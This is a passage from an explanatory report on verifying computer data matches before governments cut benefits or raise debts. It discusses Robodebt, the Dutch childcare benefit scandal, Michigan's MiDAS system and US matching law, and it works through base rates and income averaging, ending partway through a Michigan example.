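# Independent verification before automated adverse decisions: lessons from failures in public administration

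## From a data match to a decision against a person

Governments that pay benefits compare their own files with those of other agencies to find payments they should not have made. For example, a welfare agency may compare the income a worker declared with what employers reported to the tax office. When the figures disagree, the agency may conclude that it overpaid and may then issue an *adverse decision*, which is an official decision that stops, cuts or denies a payment, raises a debt or finds fraud. Clerks once did all the work between the disagreement and the decision. Computers began to take over the comparison in the 1970s, and in some later programmes software did nearly everything else as well.

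Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, traces one of the first well-known American examples of data matching to 1977, when the federal welfare department compared government payroll records with the rolls of a cash aid programme for families to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly. GAO (1984), the audit office of the US Congress, put the federal share of overpayments from misreported income and assets at more than $1 billion in five programmes in a single year. It favoured giving benefit agencies access to tax data, but thought it essential that they confirm the results before acting on anyone's eligibility. Several governments have since built systems that use such data without confirming the results before acting on them.

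### The main cases

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to late 2019 and raised debts against current and former welfare recipients. The debts were often based on a yearly tax figure that the agency had spread evenly over the year's fortnights. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives an estimate of 450,000 people affected, while *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, gives figures of about 433,000 people and A$1.73 billion in debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government abandoned the method after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of it did not comply with social security law, and then cancelled the debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, reported in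 2023, and in June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced software that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* reports that the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Compensation is still under way, and Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the government may miss its target of the end of 2027. In December 2026, three members of parliament questioned the government about a new court ruling that the State is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (van Dijk,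 Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The number of victims is uncertain, as NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation which found that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims.

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using an unemployment insurance system called MiDAS. For about two years it produced fraud findings against tens of thousands of claimants, often without an employee looking at the file. The state later reversed most of the findings it re-examined, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Since 1988, a federal rule against this kind of failure has required agencies to check the results of many computer comparisons before they cut anyone's benefit.

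Two newer cases come from Britain and New Zealand. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested they had left the country. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records before it stopped the payments. In New Zealand, people answered official notices, but the agency did not process their answers in time.

### The steps of a case

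A case can pass through seven steps: a comparison or score, an inference, verification, notice and reply, decision, recovery, and appeal. Agencies do not always take them in that order, and some leave steps out.

The process usually starts with a *computer match*, an automated comparison of two sets of records to find people whose entries disagree. A *hit* is a person whose records disagree, before anyone has checked why. Ortiz separates two forms of matching. Classic matching compares one whole file with another, so it includes people who already receive money. Front-end verification compares a single applicant's details with a database before any payment is made. A mistake at that stage can delay or block a claim, but it does not create a debt.

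Other agencies start from a *risk score*, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to be wrong or fraudulent. A score does not establish any fact about the person. Amnesty International reports that the Dutch system gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, though nationality is not evidence of how many hours a child spent in day care.

Next, the agency draws an inference that usually combines several conclusions. It may conclude from a gap between two income figures that the person earned more than they declared, that the extra earnings lowered their entitlement, and that they broke a duty to report them. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. In Robodebt, the agency calculated fortnightly income from a yearly figure by *income averaging*, which means spreading a yearly or quarterly total evenly over the weeks or fortnights within it. It also added a 10 per cent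 penalty to debts. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for that penalty, according to the overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

*Independent verification* means checking the facts behind a hit or score against a different source, such as the employer or the person, before acting on it. Australian compliance officers used to do this for about 20,000 files a year. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if they had a ready explanation. If they did not, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. A debt might follow only after these steps.

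*Notice* means telling the person what the agency alleges, what data it relied on, what the consequence would be and when a reply is due. It is partly a courtesy and partly a way to collect evidence, since the person often knows things that neither file contains. If the person doesn't reply, who loses depends on whether the agency or the person has the *burden of proof*, the duty to establish the facts. An agency that has to prove a debt cannot treat silence as proof of it, because the letter may just have gone to an old address.

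Then either a staff member decides the case or software issues a legally effective decision itself, which is called *auto-adjudication*. The consequences can also start before any finding. The Dutch tax authority, for example, put parents whom its system had selected under investigation and suspended their payments in the meantime.

To recover debts, the Australian agency deducted money from current benefits, required former recipients to enter repayment arrangements, and sent debt collectors after those who did not respond. It could also take their tax refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency neither start nor continue recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it.

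The last step is an appeal to the agency, a tribunal or a court. The *reversal rate* is the share of re-examined decisions that reviewers overturned, and it is easily mistaken for the error rate of all decisions. Suppose 1,000 people receive debts, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. The reversal rate is 60 per cent. If the reviewers got all 100 cases right, between 6 and 96 per cent of the debts were wrong, because nobody has examined the other 900.

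### Why a hit is not a finding

Two accurate records can disagree, often because they cover different periods. An Australian employer could report a worker's pay for a whole financial year, while the worker's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. American tax data was also out of date. GAO calculated that information on interest and dividends was between 2 and 14 months old when it reached the tax service, and that the central file took about another ten months to fill. Eligibility in many programmes depended on an applicant's current finances, so GAO considered tax data a source of leads only.

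The record may also belong to somebody else. Computers link records by name, address or identification number, and can mistake similar details for a match. The American file on interest and dividends lacked dates of birth, which help to distinguish people with similar details. GAO's matching software graded each match by quality so that staff could put more effort into checking the doubtful ones. In Robodebt, the software could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

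Files also have gaps. American state wage records left out federal employees, and Robodebt's software sometimes deleted details of income that recipients had already declared. Agencies may also define income differently. If a tax office counts an allowance that the benefit rules ignore, or the reverse, an honest person will have two different totals. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt handled particular allowances and payments wrongly.

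Even a real gap does not always mean that the person was overpaid. They may have earned more than they declared in a fortnight but still less than the amount at which the benefit starts to fall.

### How many flags are right

Another reason for caution is that when few recipients have been overpaid, most flags can be wrong even if the match seems accurate. In a hypothetical programme with 1,000,000 recipients, 2 per cent, or 20,000, have received too much. A match flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 of the other 980,000 wrongly. Only about 27 per cent of the 67,000 people flagged have received too much.

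In general, let *p* be the share of recipients with an overpayment, *s* the share of those people whom the match flags, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*, the base rate. If 10 per cent of recipients had received too much, the same software would be right about two thirds of the people it flagged.

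The share of flagged cases that an agency pursues therefore affects how often the flags are right. Each year, Australian officers reviewed the 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, a group with a high base rate. Robodebt's planners proposed to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The Royal Commission thought that the earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money, which means that the agency was extending its method to cases where a flag was less likely to be right, while dropping the officers' checks.

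The hypothetical match is still an excellent way to choose whom to ask. An investigator who picked recipients at random would find an overpayment 2 per cent of the time, and using the match would make the search about thirteen times as productive. But if the match were the sole ground for raising debts, nearly three in four of those debts would be wrong.

### Three jobs for a "human in the loop"

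Agencies often answer such worries by pointing to a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers three different jobs. A person who decides weighs the case and has the authority to reach a different result. A person who checks gathers evidence that the computer did not have, as the Australian officers did when they approached employers. A person who only approves looks at the output and passes it on.

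One employee may do more than one of these jobs, but doing one does not imply doing the others. For example, an official with full authority to decide may check nothing beyond the screen, and a clerk who telephones an employer may have no authority to decide. *Human review* properly means that a person examines an automated output and can change the result before it takes effect, so someone who only approves outputs is not reviewing them, whatever their job title.

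The Dutch procedure came close to reducing review to approval. By Amnesty International's account, a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. The official could in principle have checked the whole file, but without knowing which detail was in doubt. An unexplained high score also makes it easy to assume that something must be wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

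### What makes verification independent

Whether a check is independent depends mainly on where its evidence comes from, and much less on the number or seniority of the people who review the case. If an officer doubts a match, reopens the tax record and finds the same annual figure, the officer has confirmed that the computer copied the figure correctly but has learned nothing about the person's income in the fortnight in question.

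Two databases can also hold data from a single source. In the US arrangements that GAO described, the Social Security Administration collected employers' wage reports and shared them with the tax service. An agency that checked one set of wage data against the other would have compared an employer's report with a copy of the same report, including any mistakes.

The evidence must also bear on the fact in dispute. Some Robodebt recipients logged on and correctly confirmed their yearly earnings, and the agency then spread that figure over periods in which they had not worked. The recipients were a separate source from the tax file, but the agency had asked them to confirm their earnings for the year when it needed to know what they had earned in each period.

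Suppose staff in the invented programme ask employers what each of the 67,000 flagged people earned in each fortnight, and this clears 95 per cent of the wrong flags but also 5 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 17,100 right flags and 2,450 wrong ones, so about 87 per cent of the remaining flags are right, up from 27 per cent. The improvement is possible because an employer's payroll and a computer match tend to go wrong for different reasons. A second pass over the original data goes wrong for the same reasons as the first, and it could leave all 49,000 wrongly flagged people still flagged.

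## The American rule that a computer match must be verified first

Asking employers and recipients takes an agency time and money. In 1988, the US Congress required agencies to verify many computer matches before acting on them. It added this rule to the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies keep and share records about people. Congress relaxed the rule two years later and has since exempted several kinds of matching.

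### From Project Match to the 1984 systems

Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally needs a person's written consent before it gives their record to anyone else, including another agency. One exception is for a "routine use", which the U.S. Code defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies usually relied on this exception to exchange records for matching. Critics had questioned the legality of this practice since 1977, the year of the federal welfare department's payroll match, Project Match. Ortiz quotes a former Senate committee lawyer who told the House in 1983 that "routine use" was probably a bad choice of words, because many people took it to cover any exchange that agencies routinely made.

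The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that guides agencies on the Privacy Act, issued guidelines on matching in 1979. Agencies had to weigh the costs and benefits of a match beforehand, including possible harm to individuals, and report on it to OMB and Congress. In 1982 OMB replaced those reports with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and stopped applying the guidelines to comparisons that did not involve a "substantial" number of records. It also began requiring a written agreement between the agencies. A House committee concluded in 1983 that OMB had weakened the guidelines.

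Congress then made matching compulsory. A 1984 budget law required every state to set up an Income and Eligibility Verification System, which compared the rolls of Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes), Food Stamps, family cash aid and other programmes with federal tax data and other records. Lawmakers wanted to reduce mistaken payments at a time of growing budget deficits. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) explains that the 1984 law already contained a narrow verification rule. States had to verify federal tax data independently before using it to adjust a benefit, but they could use other federal data, such as Social Security's record of the benefits it paid, unverified. Separate regulations gave recipients at least 10 days' notice of a cut and a chance to appeal.

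According to GAO's *Computer Matching* (1990), most states did not collect enough cost data to judge whether the new systems were worth their cost. In February 1990, federal agencies still had no final guidelines on what data to collect about the systems.

### What the 1988 Act covers

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, argued that agencies' use of computers had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act. Congress responded two years later with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. The Act regulates the record matches that other laws allow and gives agencies no new power to match records. It also states that it does not authorise a national data bank of individuals' records from different agencies, or a direct link between those agencies' computer systems.

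The Act covers "matching programmes", which are computerised comparisons that an agency uses to decide who is eligible for a federal benefit, check that recipients still comply with the rules, or recover payments and debts. Comparisons of federal payroll and personnel files also count. The Act binds state agencies when they receive federal records for such a match. It does not cover comparisons made by hand, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

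Before exchanging any records, the agencies must sign an agreement that sets out the legal authority for the match, the savings they expect, what they know about the accuracy of the records and how they will verify the results. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must approve the agreement. The agency's inspector general sits on the board but cannot chair it. An agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the board can renew it for one more year if the match has not changed. The board normally also needs a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to pay for itself.

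The main sanction is to cut off the data. An agency may not supply records for a match if it has reason to believe that the recipient fails to verify the results or notify the people affected. This could be a severe penalty for a state that depends on federal files, but it relies on the supplying agency to find out what happens to people after the records are sent.

### Verify, notify and wait

The central rule is in section 552a(p) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a benefit, or take other adverse action, because of information from a matching programme until it has completed three steps.

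The agency must first verify the information independently, which means that it must investigate and confirm the specific information it intends to use against the person. Where they are relevant, it must establish three facts:

- the amount of the income or asset;
- whether the person actually has or had access to it for their own use;
- the period or periods when they had it.

A computer match might find a bank account with $6,000 in the name of a woman who receives Food Stamps. The balance may be a year old, and she may have spent most of it since. The account may be joint and hold only her mother's savings. Or the money may have arrived after the months for which the agency wants repayment. Any of these facts could end the case, but the match alone doesn't show whether any of them is true.

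Next, the agency must send the person a notice that states its findings and explains that they can contest them. The person should therefore learn what the agency established, not merely that two files disagreed.

Finally, the agency must wait until the person's time to reply has ended. If a statute or regulation sets a reply period for the programme, that period applies. Otherwise the person has 30 days from the date the agency mails or hands over the notice. An agency can act sooner if it determines that waiting may threaten public health or safety.

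Because verification comes first, the burden of proof stays with the agency. The agency must itself confirm the income and the period, even if the person never replies.

### The states' objections

The rule took effect for most existing matches in January 1990, after Congress had postponed it because agencies were struggling to comply. That May and June, GAO telephoned officials in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which it counted as a state, to ask about family cash aid, Food Stamps and Medicaid. Twenty-nine states had adopted the 30-day notice for at least one of the three programmes. Of the other 22, 13 had no immediate plans to adopt it. Some were waiting for Congress to change the law, and others blamed late federal guidance or the need to reprogram their computers.

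Many states also skipped verification. Almost all states matched their rolls against two Social Security files: BENDEX, which lists Social Security benefits and earnings, and SDX, which lists payments of Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with low incomes. Twenty-three states did not verify BENDEX information for any of the three programmes, and 20 did not verify SDX information. Another 14 said they checked benefit amounts only when other information made them suspicious. Most states thought verifying these files cost more than the extra accuracy was worth.

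Several officials argued that there was nothing to verify, since Social Security had both created the files and made the payments. This is a good argument when the disputed fact is a benefit amount. Social Security's own records are about the best evidence of what it paid someone in a given month, and a call to the agency would probably produce the same figure.

But BENDEX also contained employers' wage reports and the earnings of self-employed people. The states' argument does not apply to these records, because Social Security had only collected them and an employer could give better information about wages.

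The objection to the 30-day notice was its cost. Almost every state thought the period was too long, and 21 said their existing procedures, generally with a 10-day minimum, protected people well enough. During a longer wait, an agency keeps paying some people who are no longer entitled to benefits. If a recipient is wrongly getting $300 a month, 20 extra days cost about $200, so 10,000 such cases would cost $2 million. The agency can try to recover the money later, but that takes staff time, and the recipient may have spent it.

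Fourteen states also worried about unequal treatment. A woman whose rise in income was found through a match with federal data would get 30 days' notice before her benefit fell, while a neighbour who reported the same rise herself would get only 10. Giving less time to the person who reported the change is hard to defend, though Congress could also have solved the problem by giving everyone 30 days.

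The states had much less evidence for the size of the cost. Twenty-six gave GAO estimates of what the longer notice would cost, ranging from $20,000 to $10.4 million and totalling $73.8 million. GAO judged these estimates unreliable. Twenty-two included benefits that the state would overpay, but only 11 included administrative costs, and 11 came with neither a breakdown nor a method. Such estimates also omit the value of the extra time to people who use it to stop a mistaken cut.

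### The "raw hit" and the 1990 amendments

Congress changed the rule in November 1990, but the House committee that handled the bill still defended the principle behind it. In a passage that Ortiz quotes, the committee wrote that nobody should lose a benefit simply because a match had identified their name as a "raw hit", and that there could be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct".

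The committee intended the rule to prevent computers from affecting people's rights without human involvement, and to make agencies take reasonable steps to find out whether the information was accurate, complete and timely. An agency can achieve the first purpose without the second if a clerk merely approves a list of matches.

In 1988, the U.S. Congress required "an officer or employee" of the agency to verify a hit, but the amended law requires only that "the agency" do so. The committee's words about human involvement suggest that its members still expected a person to do the checking.

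The waiting period also changed in 1990. Under the 1988 text, it was 30 days or the programme's own period, whichever was longer. The programme's period now applies even if it is shorter, so the 10-day minimum for Food Stamps and Medicaid could return.

The largest change was a waiver. A Data Integrity Board can now excuse an agency from verifying the results of a match if it finds that two conditions hold:

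- the information covers only the person's identity and the amount of benefits that the agency supplying the data has paid them under a federal programme;
- there is a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate.

When a state receives federal data, the board of the federal agency that supplied it decides whether to waive verification. Even with a waiver, the agency using the data must still notify the person and wait for a reply.

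The first condition covers only a payer's record of its own payments, where the states had their best argument, and not wages, bank interest or anything else that a third party reported. The amendment therefore removed the verification requirement where the data was likely to be most reliable, and kept it for the kinds of income that cause most of the problems in data matching. The shorter notice periods applied regardless of how reliable the data was.

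OMB (1991) gave the practical reasons for the changes. States had no independent procedure for checking Social Security's data. The Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs exchanged data to decide eligibility for certain education benefits, and strict verification would have meant examining the underlying paper record in every case. OMB also accepted that a 30-day wait automatically led to overpayments for some beneficiaries.

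OMB's proposed guidance would have kept the waiver fairly narrow. A file showing the annual cost-of-living increase in each person's Social Security benefit would qualify, because the increase was the same percentage for everyone, but figures for earned income, unearned income or the number of dependants would not. OMB would also have allowed a waiver for a military file of reservists' names, ranks and duty status, which is harder to reconcile with the statute because rank and duty status are not amounts of benefit.

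To show a "high degree of confidence", an agency could present audits, past error rates or information about how quickly the data went out of date. OMB did not require a full audit. Its example was data that was 99 per cent accurate within a week of receipt, 95 per cent within two weeks and 85 per cent within three. A board that had approved such data when it was fresh would need to forbid its later use.

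OMB also wanted to require agencies to say in their notices what the adverse information was, not just that it existed. Someone told only that "records indicate" they are ineligible can't know which employer to call or which payslip to find.

OMB never published a final version. Ortiz found the proposal still on OMB's website in 2022, apparently as the current guidance. Boards have therefore had to apply the waiver without a settled standard for what counts as a high degree of confidence.

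### Matches outside the Act

An exception has a wider effect than a waiver. If a comparison is not a "matching programme", the Act does not require verification, notice or a waiting period, and the person has those protections only if another law provides them.

Exceptions in the U.S. Code dating from 1988 cover statistical work, background checks for security clearances, tax administration, and matches in which a criminal law enforcement agency gathers evidence against a named person already under investigation. Matches used to intercept tax refunds are also exempt, though for some of these programmes OMB must first find that similar rules on verification, notice and hearings apply.

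Congress later added more exceptions. In 1999 it exempted certain matches that Social Security makes with lists of prisoners. In 2010 it exempted matches by the federal health department or its inspector general concerning potential fraud, waste and abuse. In 2016 it exempted matches for audits and investigations by inspectors general across the government.

There were practical arguments for these changes. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) reports that officials in inspectors general's offices at four agencies had complained that the approval process discouraged them from matching. They also needed permission from a board of the agency's senior officials to look for problems in that agency. But Congress could have exempted these offices from board approval while keeping the requirement to verify a match before anyone cut a benefit. Someone wrongly linked to fraud by a match needs that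 check at least as much as someone whose income figure is off by a few dollars.

The Act exempts a match that uses only one agency's records, unless its purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel. As Ortiz notes, OMB reads this to mean that an agency can match its own files and act against anyone else without following the Act. Federal personnel therefore have a protection that benefit recipients lack, even though an agency's own files can also be out of date or belong to the wrong person.

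The Act also does not cover comparisons with data bought from companies. A 2013 law relaxed the procedure for matches that help detect improper payments. It gave boards 60 days to review an agreement, allowed approvals to run for up to three years and dropped the need for a specific estimate of savings.

### What later audits found

GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programmes at 14 federal agencies, with 447 agreements in total, and examined 277 of the agreements in depth. It concluded that the 1988 Act had done little to improve the quality of agencies' decisions or the analyses behind them. The auditors examined how agencies approved and justified their matches, so the finding does not mean that verification failed to catch errors in individual cases.

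Two decades later, the cost-benefit analyses were still weak. For its 2014 report, GAO reviewed seven agencies with 82 active agreements. The agreements generally contained the clauses required by law, including procedures for verifying hits. But only two of the 68 cost-benefit analyses covered all four basic elements GAO looked for: staff costs, computer costs, improper payments avoided and money recovered. Thirty-three had no estimate of the money recovered. The boards had still approved every agreement.

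More seriously, agencies disagreed about what the Act covered. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs applied it only when a computer compared two complete sets of records, and considered lookups of one person at a time exempt. The Department of Education and the health department required agreements for such lookups. So did the Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees food benefits, for states' checks against Social Security data. An applicant's protection could therefore depend on which agency was looking them up.

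The narrow reading left some important systems without agreements. One was a web service that agencies used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Another was Do Not Pay, a Treasury portal that agencies search for reasons to withhold a payment, such as a death record. Treasury officials said the portal handled only queries, and that they would seek agreements when they began to match whole batches of records.

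This distinction makes little sense to someone whose payment stops, because a mistaken entry in a death file does the same harm whether the computer finds it in a single search or in a comparison of ten million names. It makes some administrative sense, because a full agreement takes months to approve and officials may need to check an applicant the same day. But that is a reason to speed up approval, and it does not make the search result any more reliable.

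A 2009 law let states confirm the citizenship of children applying for public health coverage by matching them with Social Security records instead of requiring birth certificates. According to a policy analyst cited in GAO's report, Alabama's matches in the first year wrongly identified more than 1,000 children who would have lost benefits without verification.

Matching has also saved a good deal of money. The chairman of a House committee credited it with helping Social Security to identify more than 720,000 prisoners who were improperly receiving benefits between 1997 and 2009. New York saved an average of $62 million a year by comparing its rolls with those of other states and federal agencies. These figures, which come from supporters of matching, are a reason to run the matches, but they do not show that agencies could have skipped the checks that followed.

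GAO asked OMB to clarify which comparisons the Act covered. In August 2017 OMB replied that it considered the existing guidance sufficient. By then Congress had also ended the regular reports it received from OMB on the number of matching programmes. In 2022 Ortiz could not find a central list of these programmes. The Department of Education's website showed one current programme, although the department had announced another, due to run until March 2023, in the *Federal Register*.

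### What the Labor Department told the states

Unemployment insurance has a stricter and more detailed version of the rule. States run the programme with help from federal grants. In October 2015, two years after Michigan began using software that made fraud findings without a caseworker, the U.S. Department of Labor issued *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) to remind states of the conditions attached to those grants.

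Many states match unemployment claims against the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people who have recently started a job, to find claimants who have gone back to work. An entry may show that someone was hired, but not what they earned in each week they claimed benefits. The federal health department runs the directory and requires its users to comply with the 1988 Act, so the Act's safeguards cover ordinary state unemployment benefits as well as federal ones.

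The Labor Department also relied on older law. The Social Security Act requires states to pay unemployment benefits in full when they are due and to offer a fair hearing to people whose claims they deny. In *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that states had to pay as soon as feasible after giving the worker and the employer a chance to be heard. The department concluded that a state must investigate and contact the claimant before it establishes an overpayment, wherever the information came from. A match in a state prison database or a call to a fraud hotline therefore triggers much the same duties as a match in a federal file. This closes many of the gaps left by the exceptions to the 1988 Act, though only for unemployment insurance.

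The department was firmest about fraud. A fraud finding requires someone to judge whether the claimant is credible and whether they intended to deceive, so the department said that agency staff must make the decision and may not leave it to an automated system. It also told states to keep paying benefits that were due until they had officially determined that the person was ineligible.

In *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2017), the U.S. Department of Labor answered questions from states and their software suppliers about how to apply this rule. A state cannot establish an overpayment from a computer match alone, even if a second database confirms it. The state must check with a source such as the employer or the claimant.

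The verification rule applied even to state wage records, which employers had supplied. One state asked if it had to call the employer back, and the department said yes. The state is returning to the same source, but it is asking how much the person earned in each week, which even an accurate quarterly wage report does not show.

For the same reason, the department generally barred states from dividing quarterly wages among the weeks of the quarter. If neither the employer nor the claimant responds and the state has only the quarterly total, it cannot establish an overpayment. If one of them supplies earnings for a pay period of no more than a month, the state must try again to get weekly figures from both before it may spread the amount over the weeks in that period. The state must also account for the job's start date, if known, and give the claimant a chance to rebut the result. A monthly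 average can still be wrong for a particular week, but it limits the error to a much shorter period.

The answers also dealt with claimants who do not reply. If the state has warned them of the consequences and given them reasonable time, it can stop current payments until they get in touch. To find that it overpaid them in earlier weeks, the state needs evidence about those weeks and cannot treat their silence as proof.

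Some overpayment decisions can still be automatic. The state must first have made a reasonable attempt to reach the claimant, explained the issue and tried to get all the information it needs from them. If the claimant does not respond, and the employer or another party has supplied enough information to establish an overpayment and its amount for a given week, software can issue the decision without further staff action. This exception does not apply to fraud.

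The 2017 answers thus separate who verifies a fact from who issues the decision. Software may issue a decision on a week's wages if the employer has confirmed them, but a member of staff may not establish the same overpayment from an unverified match. Claimants who never see the message are still at risk, because their employer may have reported the right wages for the wrong person or misread the dates, and nobody will hear the claimant's side before the decision. To reduce this risk, the department expected states to use e-mail or telephone as well as post when they had the claimant's contact details, and to record their attempts.

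The states' concern about cost also shaped the timetable. When a hit raises a question about future payments, a state can hold a payment until the end of the following week while it decides. A hit on a Tuesday gives the state 10 days, until Friday of the next week. If it has not found the person ineligible by then, it must pay. A state whose law gives claimants seven days to reply can finish in time, but a state that gives them 30 days often cannot. The department confirmed that a seven-day period in state law overrides the 30 days in the 1988 Act. States therefore have a financial reason to keep the reply period short, and claimants who are slow to open their post risk missing the deadline.

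### Data pooling and new checks since 2025

In March 2025, President Trump signed two orders that greatly widened the scope for federal matching. To help find waste, fraud and abuse, Executive Order 14243 directed agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Executive Order 14249, signed five days later, called for the Treasury to screen more payments before releasing them. Agencies were to revise their privacy notices so that giving the Treasury records for this screening would count as a routine use.

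Neither order repealed the 1988 Act. A new routine use can make it lawful to disclose a record, but an agency that uses the record in a matching programme still needs an agreement. It must also verify a match before it cuts a benefit, unless a board has granted a waiver. It is less clear which comparisons count as matching programmes. If the Treasury's 2013 view still held, Do Not Pay could handle any number of individual queries without coming under the Act.

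In May 2025 the government announced that state and local agencies could search SAVE, the immigration-status service that GAO had described, by Social Security number and look up many people at once, including to check voter rolls. Bulk searches weaken the old argument that SAVE was exempt because it looked up one person at a time. However, the Act's definition covers benefits, debts and federal personnel, not voter registration. A voter whom the system wrongly identifies as a non-citizen may therefore have to rely on election law for notice and a chance to reply.

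Medicaid will soon depend more heavily on data matching too. A July 2025 law requires many adults to show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity, or a minimum income, to keep their coverage. States must apply the rule by January 2027 unless the federal health department gives them more time. States must first try to confirm compliance from reliable data they already have, such as payroll records, without asking the person for more information where possible.

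If the state cannot confirm that a person complies, it must send them a notice and allow 30 days for them to show that they comply or are exempt. People who already have coverage keep it during those 30 days. Before ending someone's coverage, the state must check whether they qualify on another ground and offer them a fair hearing.

This procedure keeps the notice and the wait but reverses the burden of proof. The 1988 Act requires an agency that finds unexpected income to confirm it before cutting a benefit, whereas the Medicaid law lets an agency that finds no record of work end coverage if the person does not supply proof. A cleaner paid in cash may have worked all 80 hours without appearing in any payroll file.

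## Income averaging and the false debts it produced

Under the American rule, an agency that finds extra income must establish when the person had it. The tax data behind Robodebt and the wage records behind Michigan's system were often not detailed enough to show this. Both systems instead spread a total evenly over time and treated the result as evidence that people had earned money while claiming benefits.

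### The calculation

The formula is

assumed income per period = total income ÷ number of periods.

Robodebt's software took the pay that an employer had reported to the tax office and divided it by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had given for the job. Employers did not have to give exact dates and could enter the whole financial year (July to June), in which case the software divided by 26. Michigan's system divided a quarter's wages by 13 weeks.

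As the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains, the tax office had to find a "high confidence match" for a recipient's identity before it supplied any income data. This made the agency less likely to use a stranger's pay, but it did not show when the recipient had earned the money.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount in every period. If a person works for only part of the year, it assigns some of their pay to months when they had no job. For a casual worker, it moves pay from busy fortnights to quiet ones. Students are especially likely to be affected because the Australian academic year starts in the middle of the tax year. Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year, then stopped work to study and claimed a student payment. The agency averaged her wages over all 12 months. Her court case led the government to admit in 2019 that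 the scheme was unlawful.

### A worked example

Suppose a single person without children earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year they claim Newstart, the main unemployment payment at the time, and correctly report no income. The employer reports A$19,500 for the whole year. Averaging gives

A$19,500 ÷ 26 = A$750 a fortnight.

In July 2016 this person's full Newstart payment was A$527.60 a fortnight, according to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*. The income test reduces it as follows if they earn A$750:

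- the first A$104 has no effect;
- the next A$150 reduces the payment by 50 cents in the dollar, or A$75;
- the remaining A$496 reduces it by 60 cents in the dollar, or A$297.60.

The total reduction is A$372.60, which leaves a payment of A$155. Since the person received the full A$527.60, the agency concludes that it overpaid them by A$372.60 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$4,843.80 in all. Although the person owes nothing, the agency adds the 10 per cent penalty and demands A$5,328.18.

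The result depends slightly on the year. *Newstart allowance*, the documentation for a benefit calculator, lists both thresholds as A$2 lower in 2015–16, which would add A$15.60 to the false debt before the penalty. The first years that Robodebt reviewed had a stricter test. Klapdor's *Raising the allowance income free area* explains that payments then began to fall at A$62 of income and fell faster above A$250. Under that test, the same averaged income would have produced a false debt of A$5,122.

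Suppose a second person has the same job but claims Newstart while working, hides the wages and stops claiming when the job ends. Newstart stopped altogether at A$1,023 of income a fortnight, so this person must repay all 13 payments in full, or A$6,858.80. Averaging again gives an income of A$750 a fortnight and a debt of A$4,843.80. The method therefore produces the same debt for an honest person who owes nothing and a dishonest one who owes about A$2,000 more than the calculated amount.

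Whether the software found a debt could depend on the employment dates the employer reported. If the first person's employer had reported that the job lasted from July to December, the software would have divided A$19,500 by 13, assigned A$1,500 to each fortnight the person actually worked, and found no debt.

Averaging can also be harmless when pay varies. If someone claims for the whole year and always earns between A$254 and A$1,023 a fortnight, each extra dollar reduces the payment by 60 cents. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out over the year if the agency sets one against the other. Errors arise when pay crosses a threshold or when the average includes time off benefits. These errors sometimes favour the recipient. A person who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$48 of benefit, but their average of A$100 is too low to reduce the payment.

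### The quarterly version in Michigan

An American worker earns $650 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses the job. For the remaining seven weeks, they claim unemployment benefits and correctly report no earnings. The employer reports $3,900 for the quarter, which averages $300 a week over the 13 weeks. The claimant appears to have hidden $300 a week for seven weeks, or $2,100.

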